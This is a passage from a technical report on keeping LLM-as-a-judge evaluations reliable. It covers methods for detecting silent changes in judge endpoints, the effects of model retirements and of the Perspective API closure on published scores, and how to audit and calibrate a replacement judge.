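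Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of 1,498 assistant replies with human ratings, and on TL;DR, a set of 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts. The main judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each simulated stream had 1,200 live answers, and after every fifth answer the judge graded one of 200 anchors. One staged change replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro remained the judge but was told to grade more strictly.

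| Staged change | Result on HelpSteer2 | Result on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model | Detected in 60 of 60 runs | Detected in 50 of 60 runs |
| Stricter prompt | Blamed on the judge in 110 of 120 | Blamed on the judge in 120 of 120 |
| Worse product, same judge | Blamed on the product in 41 of 60 and on the judge in 2 | Blamed on the product in 56 of 60 and on the judge in 2 |

Detecting the change in 60 of 60 runs is impressive because the new model moved the average score on each rubric by no more than 0.07. The count seems to include two runs in which the alarm went off before the change, since the detection rate is 97% in another comparison in the paper, which leaves out early alarms. Detection was also slow, with a typical delay of 498 live answers, or about 100 anchor gradings.

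The stricter prompt is the better test of the blame rule because the live monitor reacts only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could never have led it to identify the product as the cause. The stricter prompt lowered most scores, by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR, and the rule still identified the judge as the cause in most runs. A longer wait made the rule more accurate on HelpSteer2, where it was right in 110 of the 120 runs, compared with 91 when the wait was only 50 answers.

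In half of those 120 runs, Li had also made the product worse. The rule can return only one verdict, and Li counts "judge" as correct in these cases. This is reasonable, since a team can't trust the live alarm after its judge has changed, but 53 of the 110 correct verdicts came from runs in which the product had also become worse.

Using too few anchors can lead to identifying the wrong cause. With 50 anchors and one grading per 20 live answers, Li's method detected the new judge model in only 4 of 60 runs. With the same anchors and a short wait, it wrongly attributed an artificial 0.25 drop in the judge's HelpSteer2 scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The live monitor had more data, so it raised its alarm long before the anchors did.

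Extra anchor gradings cost little. Li estimated that a call to the main judge cost about 0.16 cents, so 240 anchor gradings per 1,200 live answers cost about 37 cents. Collecting the human scores would usually cost more, but both datasets already had them.

Li staged all of these changes. The new judge model was also a different product with its own name, so the experiment shows how the method would respond to a silent change of that size, not how often such changes happen. The simulations replayed one stored score per answer and judge, which removed run-to-run noise. With a live judge, noise would probably lengthen the delay. It would also make the baseline slightly uncertain, so a team should grade each anchor several times at the start.

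An older method, Page–Hinkley, adds up departures from the baseline and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. Li set its threshold using 60 simulated streams without a change. Page–Hinkley gave few false alarms but detected the more lenient model in only 8% of the HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of the TL;DR runs. The choice of method mattered less for large changes. On TL;DR, both methods detected the stricter prompt every time.

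### What an anchor set can miss

A change in the judge may affect only answers that few anchors cover. Suppose 10% of the shop's anchors are about warranties and a new judge version scores those answers 10 points lower. The average anchor score then falls by only 1 point. Li's method has this weakness too, because it pools anchors from all topics. Separate bets for each topic would detect the change more easily once they had enough data, but they would need more anchors and a higher alarm threshold.

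Anchors also go out of date. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, the stored headphones answer becomes wrong. A judge with the new policy in its prompt will correctly mark it down, and the anchor test will raise an alarm. Li recommends refreshing the anchors periodically, with new human scores based on the current standard. The shop should grade the old and new sets with the same judge on the same day. Otherwise it can't tell whether a different average comes from the new anchors or a new judge.

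Frozen anchors also can't reveal what Kleinkop and colleagues call judge drift, in which an unchanged judge agrees less with people because the live cases have changed. The anchors contain only the old kinds of cases.

The remedy is a regular supply of new human scores. The recommendation service in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* gives human reviewers a weekly sample of explanations that the judge accepted, sent back for revision or rejected. The service compares the judge with the spread of opinion among its human raters instead of using a fixed pass mark, which is sensible because a judge can't be expected to match people more closely than they match each other. During a large online test, the judge stayed within that range every week, so the service never had to retune it.

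When the judge and the chatbot change at the same time, the shop needs comparisons that hold one of them fixed. It can use today's judge to grade stored live answers from before and after the scores fell. Any remaining gap comes from the chatbot or the customers' questions. To separate those two, the shop can send last month's questions to today's chatbot and grade the new answers alongside the old ones. These comparisons work even after the provider has withdrawn the old judge, as long as the shop kept its questions and answers.

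### Reading the probabilities of a single token

Anchors detect a change through its effect on scores. Other methods monitor the endpoint, the address at which a provider serves a model, for any change in the model's output. This can be much cheaper because the test prompts don't need to involve grading.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. A log probability is the logarithm of a token's probability. These numbers vary slightly between identical calls, mostly because of the batch effects described earlier, so the method averages them over several calls. Its test statistic is the average change per token:

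$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{before}} - \bar a_i^{\text{after}}\right|$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$. The test then shuffles the "before" and "after" replies many times. If the real $S$ is larger than almost all the shuffled values, the endpoint has probably changed.

Probabilities contain far more information than replies. Suppose a model update moves one token from 55% to 52% and another from 45% to 48%. Their log probabilities change by 0.056 and 0.065, so $S$ is 0.06. A few calls can reveal this if the usual variation is much smaller. A team that saw only the sampled tokens would need more than 4,000 replies before the update and as many after it for an 80% chance of noticing the change.

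To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made small changes to five open-weight models. The test could often detect a single step of fine-tuning, which means one small update of the weights on one example. They also estimated the cost of checking an endpoint every hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices:

| Method | Cost per year | Accuracy at telling changed models from unchanged ones (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
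|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Comparing the text of replies to 25 prompts | $146 | 0.67 |
| Scores on 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |

They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Choosing open weights doesn't guarantee stability, because although the published weights are fixed, the company that hosts them can change the software, the numerical precision or the system prompt, or serve another model.

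Most of the endpoints belonged to companies that host open-weight models, so the rates are more informative than the totals. The endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three suspected changes in 11.3 years of combined monitoring, or about one per endpoint every four years. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or about one per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes. One of them was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a snapshot that Liu later suspected had been silently updated, but its monitoring ended in December 2025, months before Liu's experiments.

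These rates probably leave out many small changes. To avoid false alarms, the survey counted a change only if $S$ rose above 1.0 and was far outside the endpoint's normal range. An average change of 1.0 in log probability means tokens typically became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The survey would therefore not have counted the update from 55% to 52%.

Nobody confirmed the suspected changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 suspected changes was probably superficial. At the provider Chutes, the tokens' names changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a correction to the software that turns tokens into text.

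### Prompts that leave two tokens nearly tied

Many endpoints don't return log probabilities. In February 2026, a group with several of the same members published a method that needs only the text of the reply, called Black-Box Border Input Tracking, or B3IT (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

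Near-ties make borderline grades noisy, but they also make changes easier to detect. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and an update moves them to 50.5% and 49.5%. At temperature 1, detecting that shift would take tens of thousands of replies. At temperature 0.01, the formula given earlier raises the ratio of the two probabilities to the power of 100, so the likelier token's share rises from 50% to 88%. At temperature 0, rounding decides each near-tie, and a small update can be enough to make one token appear every time.

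B3IT finds border inputs by trial and error. It sends many short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce differing replies. It then samples each of these prompts 50 times as a reference. For later checks, it sends five of them three times each and compares the replies with the reference. If a prompt is evenly split between two tokens, an unchanged model will give three identical replies a quarter of the time, so that result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance of it happening on all five prompts is only about one in 1,000.

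On modified open-weight models, B3IT was nearly as accurate as reading log probabilities. Hourly checks with B3IT at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $2.20 a year, compared with $67 for the best competing method that also used only text. B3IT found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified lasting changes on eight. An earlier public announcement by the provider Together AI confirms one of these changes, a redirect of requests from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion. The selection rules favored inexpensive endpoints, so the high rate of change is weak evidence about the large closed models that many teams use as judges.

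### Fingerprints from ordinary replies

B3IT needs new border inputs for each endpoint and may need to search for them again after a change. Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, uses the same prompts for every model. It makes 800 short requests, converts each reply into a list of numbers representing its content, and compares the resulting "fingerprint" with an earlier one. Like Li's method, it accumulates evidence over repeated checks so that frequent testing doesn't cause many false alarms.

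In controlled tests, the system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software or lower numerical precision at the next fingerprint. Detecting a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints (14,400 requests). In real use, the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and the company confirmed that a hardware failure had made it switch to another supplier's machines.

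Ordinary text can serve the same purpose. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) generated thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets with each of five OpenAI models and could tell the models apart by features such as vocabulary, emotional tone and variety of words. A team whose judge writes explanations already has suitable text and could try this without extra calls. Explanations of different answers would have to be compared with care, so the safest choice is the explanations of the anchors, where the graded answers stay the same.

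Other methods test whether an endpoint serves the model it advertises. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by how often they give particular one-token answers, much as the relay audit described earlier does. *API-TAIL* (2026) accounts for providers that may ignore the requested temperature or add their own system prompt, but it needs a copy of the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed judges such as GPT or Claude.

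A change that affects only a few requests is hard to detect with any of these methods. In the 2025 Claude fault, the routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a tester would have needed 373 requests for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), halving the affected share doubles the number of requests needed if the substitute model gives answers that the real one almost never gives, and quadruples it if the two models' answers overlap heavily.

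### When a detected change doesn't matter

An endpoint can change without changing any grades. If an update lowers the probability of a pass verdict from 99% to 98.9%, a method that uses log probabilities might detect the change, but the verdict at temperature 0 stays the same. The most sensitive methods will therefore raise many alarms that a team can ignore.

*AgentProv* (2026) compares three tests on the same nine endpoints and shows how much the result depends on what a test measures. AgentProv's own test measures which tools a model chooses when it works as an agent, and it found no significant difference from the expected model at seven endpoints. The other two tests examine the text itself. One accepted only one endpoint, and the other accepted two. Hidden system prompts and small formatting differences can change the wording of a reply without changing which tool the model picks.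 A judge's explanation might likewise change while its score stays the same.

A test that reads one token in reply to "x" could also miss a real change, such as one that makes a judge stop reasoning earlier, and it can't detect an edit to the team's own grading prompt. An endpoint test that finds no change is therefore weaker evidence of a stable judge than stable anchor scores are. The two work well together, because a team can test the endpoint every hour for pennies and regrade the whole anchor set when the test detects a change. It should still regrade the anchors on a schedule in case the endpoint test misses something.

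### Judges with hidden probabilities or a fixed temperature

The cheapest methods depend on API features that many judges lack:

| Method | Needs log probabilities? | Needs temperature 0 or close to it? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrading anchors | No | No | Stored answers, plus human scores for Li's version |
| Log-probability tracking | Yes | No | Very short replies to keep the cost low |
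| B3IT | No | Yes | A visible first word, even if the model reasons first |
| Stability Monitor | No | No, but the settings must stay the same | 800 short requests per check |
| Text features | No | No | A large collection of comparable texts |

In Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 survey, only 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded (23%) returned log probabilities. Support can also differ between related models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reports that GPT-5 models reject requests for log probabilities with an error that reasoning models don't support them, although GPT-5.1 did return some. Providers can also make the method more expensive while still returning log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenRouter requests for GPT-4.1 began to require at least 16 output tokens instead of one.

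B3IT loses most of its power with judges that don't accept a low temperature, such as GPT-5 mini. A gateway can cause the same problem by silently dropping the temperature setting, as OpenRouter does for Claude Opus 4.7. Almost any prompt with two plausible answers would then look like a border input, and small changes would no longer stand out.

B3IT can use the first word of a model's reasoning if the API shows it, but the method failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints that hid the reasoning. Even where the reasoning is visible, the model may have to produce many tokens before it gives a usable reply, which makes each check more expensive.

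A team can still regrade its anchors when the judge's temperature is fixed and its probabilities are hidden, because regrading requires only the scores. Scores are noisier at temperature 1, so the team needs more anchors or more calls per anchor. In the shop's paired test, doubling the run noise from 4 points to 8 would raise the standard deviation of the differences from 8 points to about 12.6, and detecting a 2-point shift would take about 314 anchors instead of 125.

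## What becomes of published scores when the judge is retired?

When a provider retires a judge, its existing scores are as good as before, but nobody can score a new system on the same scale. Anchors don't solve this, because the old judge has to be running to grade anything. Many of the judges in the experiments described so far have already been retired or will be by the end of January 2027.

### The current timetable

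The dates for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI, and those for Claude from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Google's come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements.

| Judge model | Shutdown date | Notice | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 30, 2026 | 61 days | They fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | December 1, 2026 | 29 days | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers them |
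| Gemini 2.5 Flash | December 1, 2026 | 29 days | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answers them |
| o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | December 11, 2026 | 6 months | They fail |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | January 14, 2027 | 3 months | They fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 22, 2027 | 60 days | They fail |

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialized variants and possibly only two weeks for previews. GPT-5 and o3 got the full six months, but OpenAI announced the end of the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models on October 14, only three months ahead. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the schedule lists no such reason. A team can check for shutdown dates automatically, because OpenAI's API can return them with its list of models.

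OpenAI also recommends a replacement for each model, but the recommendation can change. In July 2026, *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the successor to GPT-5, but the current schedule recommends GPT-6.1 Sol. Two teams that followed OpenAI's advice a few months apart would have different judges. For the GPT-4 snapshots that ended in March 2026, OpenAI suggested GPT-5 or GPT-4.1. A team that switched on the last day will have to change its judge again within ten months.

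Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model and publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each current one. For Claude Opus 5.5, that date is September 22, 2027. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was October 15, 2026, so Anthropic could now announce its retirement at any time. Amazon Bedrock sets its own dates for Claude models. According to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, that model will stay on Bedrock until at least April 16, 2027. This matches Anthropic's earliest date, but Bedrock's legacy period is at least six months. A judge may therefore remain available longer on Bedrock than on Anthropic's API.

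The settings used for published scores can become unavailable before the judge is retired. The version of Anthropic's API dated October 21, 2026 rejects the temperature setting for every model. A team that published scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0 has to keep using an earlier version of the API to grade new answers the same way.

Google's dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro were the hardest to plan around. In June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave October 16 as the earliest possible shutdown date. On September 18, Google limited the 2.5 models to people who had used them before, but said that the models were not deprecated and would run until further notice. On November 2, it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. In the forum thread *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a developer reports an error when calling the model from a new project, although the model's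 listed shutdown date had not changed. The limit on new users could therefore prevent an outside researcher from checking published scores with the same judge, while the team that published them could still use it.

Since December 1, requests to the old model names have worked again, but newer models answer them, which is easy to miss. Repeating Ayyagari's ten runs through the Gemini API under the name gemini-2.5-pro would measure Gemini 3.8 Flash. Repeating Lau's temperature-0 test with gemini-2.5-flash would be worse, because Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite now answers those requests and ignores the temperature setting.

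### The last GPT-4 snapshots

OpenAI gave two shutdown dates for gpt-4-1106-preview, a GPT-4 snapshot from November 2023. Its July schedule lists the snapshot under both March 26, 2026, with gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0125-preview, and October 23. An email that OpenAI sent to developers in April also gave the October date. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, a user pointed out that the snapshot had already stopped working in March. The October date probably applies only to customers' fine-tuned versions, which is how the same user recorded it in a later list.

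The remaining snapshots, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, were scheduled to shut down on October 23. OpenAI no longer lists them among its upcoming shutdowns, so they have presumably been shut down too. Without gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, nobody can repeat Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of GPT-4 in March and June 2023. The judge in OpenAI's example of a grading request, o4-mini-2025-04-16, had the same shutdown date.

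The next snapshot to be shut down, on January 14, 2027, is gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which Liu suspected of changing silently. That dispute is still open, and after the shutdown only Liu's stored replies and weights could show what went wrong in June.

### Benchmarks that lose their judge

Retirement matters most for benchmarks that keep adding new systems to a ranking:

| Benchmark | What the judge grades | Judge | Judge's shutdown date |
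|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Conversations with chat assistants | GPT-4 | October 23, 2026, for the last snapshots |
| MTMCS-Bench | Safety and helpfulness in conversations about images | GPT-5 mini | December 11, 2026 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity of text that models write | Perspective API | December 31, 2026 |
| HELM's toxicity scores | Toxicity of text that models write | Perspective API | December 31, 2026 |
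| MÖVE | Answers to tasks from the German public sector | GPT-4o mini | January 14, 2027 |

MT-Bench scores were already hard to extend, because "GPT-4" could mean any of several snapshots. If a paper gives only that name, readers can't tell from it which snapshot produced the scores.

MÖVE ranks 39 models. A 40th that arrives in February 2027 will need a different judge because the original will have been retired. Neighboring models have such close scores that switching judges could put the new one many places too high or too low. To rank it fairly, Dalerci and colleagues would have to regrade the stored answers of the other 39 models with the new judge.

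### A judge that disappeared during a study

Sunkavalli lost access to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, partway through the essay audit. After the judges had scored the Portuguese essays but before the English scoring began, the hosting platform marked the model as "legacy" and then refused the project's requests. One English reply got through 95 seconds after the first refusal, but Sunkavalli excluded it from the analysis. The preregistered plan did not allow replacing Sonnet 4 with another model.

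Sonnet 4's Portuguese scores were complete, so Sunkavalli could still calculate the 45-point shift between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. But nobody can use this setup anymore to test whether the shift also occurs in English. That test would have been useful because Sonnet 4.6 was harsher than Sonnet 4.5 in Portuguese but milder in English. Sonnet 4 was also missing from a later check of whether the judges had memorized the essays from their training data.

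Sunkavalli published the raw replies from every call, so other researchers can recalculate every result, including those for Sonnet 4. After the main analysis, Sunkavalli used only the stored scores to test ways to correct the judges' severity, the effect of a pass mark and the paired test for detecting a changed judge. But testing whether judges give more independent marks when they score each of the five criteria separately took 3,750 new calls, because the judges had never graded the essays that way.

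### What stored records make possible

A team's options after a retirement depend on what it kept:

| Task | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Find empty or misread replies and recalculate averages | The judge's full replies |
| Estimate the old judge's run-to-run variance | Repeated scores from before the retirement |
| Check the old scores against people | The graded outputs and human graders |
| Compare the old systems under a new judge | The questions and the systems' outputs |
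| Test a newly suspected bias with edited answers | The old judge |
| Score a new system on the old scale | The old judge |

Suppose the provider retires the online shop's judge after it has given the old chatbot an average of 0.86. The shop then launches a new chatbot, and a new judge gives it 0.81. The lower score could reflect a decline in quality or harsher grading. If the shop kept the old chatbot's answers and the new judge gives them 0.77, the new chatbot probably did better, provided that both sets of questions were about equally hard. The shop can still only estimate what the old judge would have given the new chatbot, and the estimate adds its own error.

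The stored outputs are often more valuable than the scores. The systems on an old leaderboard are also retired, and a team that saved only their scores can't regenerate the outputs for a new judge to score. If the benchmark compares each system with a reference system, the team needs the reference answers too.

Regrading with a new judge doesn't prove the old scores right or wrong. If the new judge reverses a published ranking, either judge could be mistaken, and human grades are the best way to decide between them. Records can also disappear with the service that stores them. OpenAI's Evals platform, where users could run graders and view the results, was due to shut down on November 30, 2026, so any team that kept its verdicts only there needed to save a copy before then.

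### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API is the clearest case of a judge that a whole research field relied on. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, launched the toxicity classifier in 2017 and will close it on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. The company is not offering direct help with migration.

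In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) identified 241 papers that used or studied the Perspective classifier. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and another 29 to filter training data. The true number is probably higher, because they could not obtain the full text of 57 papers from their search, and following citations turned up 12 papers that the search had missed. The split between uses is also approximate, since one researcher classified the papers by hand and GPT-5 mini, used as a check, agreed on the type of use 80.3% of the time.

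Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026 to preserve some of what will be lost when it closes. They published scores for 5.9 million texts, along with the time of each request because Perspective has no public version numbers. Most scoring failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support. The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, so later researchers will have to find the texts in the original datasets, some of which may have disappeared.

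Researchers can compare any successor to Perspective with the fixed set of scores in the archive. But they can't use the archive to keep running RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark in which a language model continues the opening of a sentence and Perspective scores the continuation. A new model will write new continuations, which the archive can't contain. They also can't use it to confirm scores published in 2020, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier in the meantime.

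Replacing Perspective with another classifier can change toxicity scores even if both apply the same standard. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective processed only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that was missing from its published documentation. If a model wrote a polite opening followed by an insult at character 600, Perspective would have missed the insult, and a new judge that processes the whole reply would give it a higher score. Researchers who regrade old outputs would need to know about the limit to understand the difference.

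The closure also makes known biases harder to explain. In Jigsaw's early tests, the classifier rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Researchers can use the archived scores to measure such patterns, but not to trace them to the training data or the people who labeled it. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and labeling guidelines. If Jigsaw released the models, researchers could again score new texts on the old scale.

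### Would open-weight judges solve the problem?

A benchmark could avoid most of this by using an open-weight judge from the start, as Hartmann and colleagues recommend for new projects. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which test whether models comply with harmful requests, already use one. Anyone with a copy of the judge's files can run it for as long as suitable hardware and software exist. A team can also refuse a bad upgrade. When Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of research proposals the same score, users of version 3.1 could stay on that version. Users of a closed judge can postpone an upgrade only until the provider retires the old version.

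The main objection is that closed judges may grade better. Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays offer a direct comparison. The last column below removes each judge's average severity $s$ from its typical error $E$, using $\sqrt{E^2 - s^2}$, since a team with human scores can correct a constant offset:

| Judge | Open weights? | Correlation with human scores | Typical error in points | Typical error without severity |
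|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 0.49 | 166 | 157 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 0.53 | 165 | 160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | No | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.50 | 183 | 180 |

Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation. Sonnet 4.6 was the best judge in the last column, but Qwen3 32B and Llama 4 Maverick came within 7 points of it on a scale of 1,000. Llama 3.3 was clearly worse. On the English essays, only Qwen3 32B came closer to a human grader than the two graders came to each other, and it did so on just one set. Among these models, the closed judges had no large advantage in grading essays.

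The audit doesn't settle how large the gap is today, because it didn't include newer closed models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and none of its judges reasoned before scoring. The gap may be wider for work that needs expert knowledge, such as finding faults in research papers. Toxicity scoring partly supports the objection. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective outperformed academic models at detecting hate speech in realistic conditions, although Perspective also performed poorly. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers seven languages to Perspective's 18 and was trained on data that Jigsaw had published.

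A judge's verdicts depend on its prompt as well as its weights. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open-weight safety classifiers, take their definition of harmful content from a prompt, so two teams with identical weights but different prompts can reach different verdicts. A benchmark therefore has to preserve the prompt as carefully as the model.

Another objection is that most people don't run open-weight judges themselves. The companies that host these models can withdraw them or, as Chauvin and colleagues' survey suggested, change how they serve them.

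If a host changes or drops an open-weight judge, a team can move to another host or run its own copy, which it can also use to check whether the host's scores are still right. Running a large judge privately takes expensive hardware, though. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.3 70B take up about 140 gigabytes, and those of Qwen3 32B about 64. A benchmark's maintainers might accept that expense more easily than a small team that wants to grade a few hundred answers.

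Keeping the same judge for years also has drawbacks. The judge will lack information about recent events unless the prompt supplies it, and it may miss mistakes by systems that have become more capable than it is. Developers can use public weights to train a system to get high scores from that judge. An old open-weight judge keeps new scores comparable with old ones, but the comparison becomes less useful if the judge can no longer distinguish good answers from bad.

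Providers of closed models could make it possible to use a judge after its retirement. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but has given no date. Hartmann and colleagues suggest an independent body could take over tools that companies retire. They point to Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that began at Meta and moved to the nonprofit MLCommons in 2022.

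Until such arrangements exist for judge models, a benchmark that will add systems for years should use an open-weight judge if one grades nearly as well as a closed one on a sample with human scores. For a single comparison of a fixed set of systems, the more accurate judge is the better choice even if it is closed, as long as the team stores the systems' outputs and the judge's replies.

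## How should a judge be replaced, and what should be recorded?

A team should replace a judge while the old one still works, so that both can grade the same stored outputs. Comparing their scores shows whether the team can correct the difference with simple arithmetic, has to regrade its old outputs, or should reject the new judge.

### Grading the same outputs with both judges

Suppose the provider will retire the online shop's judge in 60 days and the team has chosen a successor. The team first freezes a sample of 100 old chatbot answers. The sample should cover every topic the shop cares about and include answers that people have rated as clearly good, clearly bad and close to the pass mark. A sample of only typical answers can't show whether the new judge recognizes a terrible one.

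Both judges then grade all 100 answers over the same few days, at least twice each. The repeats show how much of the difference between the judges is noise. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 on 220 research proposals, 27% of the top-scoring 30% changed. But 18% changed when they ran GPT-5.5 again, so the new version accounts for only about nine percentage points.

The prompt should stay the same in this first comparison. If the team changes the model and the prompt together, it can't tell which one moved the scores. If the new judge needs different instructions, the team can test them afterwards. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (2026) reports an extreme case in which ChatGPT graded the same eight Gemini outputs under three judge versions, apparently versions of the grading prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 under the first, 8 under the second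 and 10 under the third. Eight outputs is a small sample, but because the outputs didn't change, the difference must have come from the grading.

The team should also compare the judges on each topic separately. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that users set limits for each category of risk and adopt an updated model only if it stays within them, because an overall average can hide a serious decline in one category. The shop might accept a small shift on delivery questions but none on product safety.

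### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang turned this kind of comparison into a short audit. Its three questions match the three kinds of version change described earlier, and the team asks them in order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge lost resolution? | More than half of its scores are the same, or it separates sound anchors from flawed ones by less than 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
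| Has the order of the anchors changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than repeated runs of either version do | Regrade the old outputs, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree on pass or fail for more than 10% of the anchors | Calibrate the scores |

The audit checks resolution first because no correction can help if the judge gives nearly everything the same score. The separation figure is the gap between the average scores of sound and flawed anchors, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. Grading 48 anchors twice with each of the two versions takes 192 calls.

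Zhang and Yang set the thresholds by convention and made them a formal rule only after they had seen part of their data. The rule's success on the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral pairs is therefore weak evidence that it works elsewhere. They then applied the unchanged thresholds to two new pairs, which is a better test. The rule recommended calibration for both. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, disagreement about which proposals passed fell from 33% to 19% on the larger set after a correction based on the anchors. Nobody tested whether calibration helped for the other pair, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro.

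These two tests used thresholds only for the first and third questions. Applied literally, the second question would have required regrading after the GPT change too, because the two versions' rankings correlated at 0.85, below the 0.89 and 0.92 for repeated runs. The Qwen pair also fails on the second question, although Zhang and Yang treat it mainly as a change of origin. For a team that only compares scores with a pass mark, calibration may therefore be enough after a small change in order, but a team that publishes a ranking should regrade.

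The choice of anchors matters more than having a very large number. For the two healthy open-weight pairs, 16 to 24 anchors gave the same diagnosis as all 48 in at least 94% of trials, provided they included both sound and flawed proposals. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors without regard to quality, 62% of the samples had too few of one kind to calculate the separation. Results close to a threshold need more anchors. The GPT pair disagreed on 12.5% of the anchors, just above the 10% limit, and smaller sets gave the same diagnosis as the full set only about 70% of the time.

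The audit is less well tested for switches to a different model family, which a team may have to make when its judge model is retired. Across twelve pairs of judges from different families, average scores differed by up to 1.6 standard deviations, and the two judges disagreed on up to 59% of pass/fail decisions.

### Correcting an offset by hand

If the order is intact and the new judge is simply harsher or milder, the team can correct its scores by the average difference. Five of the shop's stored answers are enough to show the method:

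| Answer | Old judge | New judge | Difference | New score plus 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 65 | −9 | 73 |
| B | 88 | 83 | −5 | 91 |
| C | 92 | 82 | −10 | 90 |
| D | 81 | 74 | −7 | 82 |
| E | 95 | 86 | −9 | 94 |
| Average | 86 | 78 | −8 | 86 |

The new judge scores answers 8 points lower on average than the old judge, so the team adds 8 to its scores before comparing them with the old judge's scores. If next week's answers average 80 under the new judge, their estimated average on the old scale is 88.

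The correction works better for averages than for single answers. The old judge gave answer B 88, and it now has 91. If the pass mark is 90, answer B used to fail and now passes, even though the two averages match.

Five answers are also too few to estimate the offset reliably. If the differences have a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the earlier paired test, the standard error of the offset is 3.6 points with five answers and 0.8 points with 100.

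Matching the old judge also preserves its errors. The shop's old judge scored 6 points below the human panel. Adding 8 points to the new judge's scores keeps them comparable with the old ones, but they are still 6 points too low. To match the panel, the team would have to add 14. It should decide which scale it wants and keep the uncorrected scores so that it can switch later.

### How much calibration helped with essays

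Sunkavalli tested calibration against human scores on the Portuguese essays. The errors below are averages over the twelve judges, measured on essays that played no part in the calibration:

| Correction | Human-scored essays used | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear map | 100 | 154 |
| Matching percentiles | 100 | 178 |

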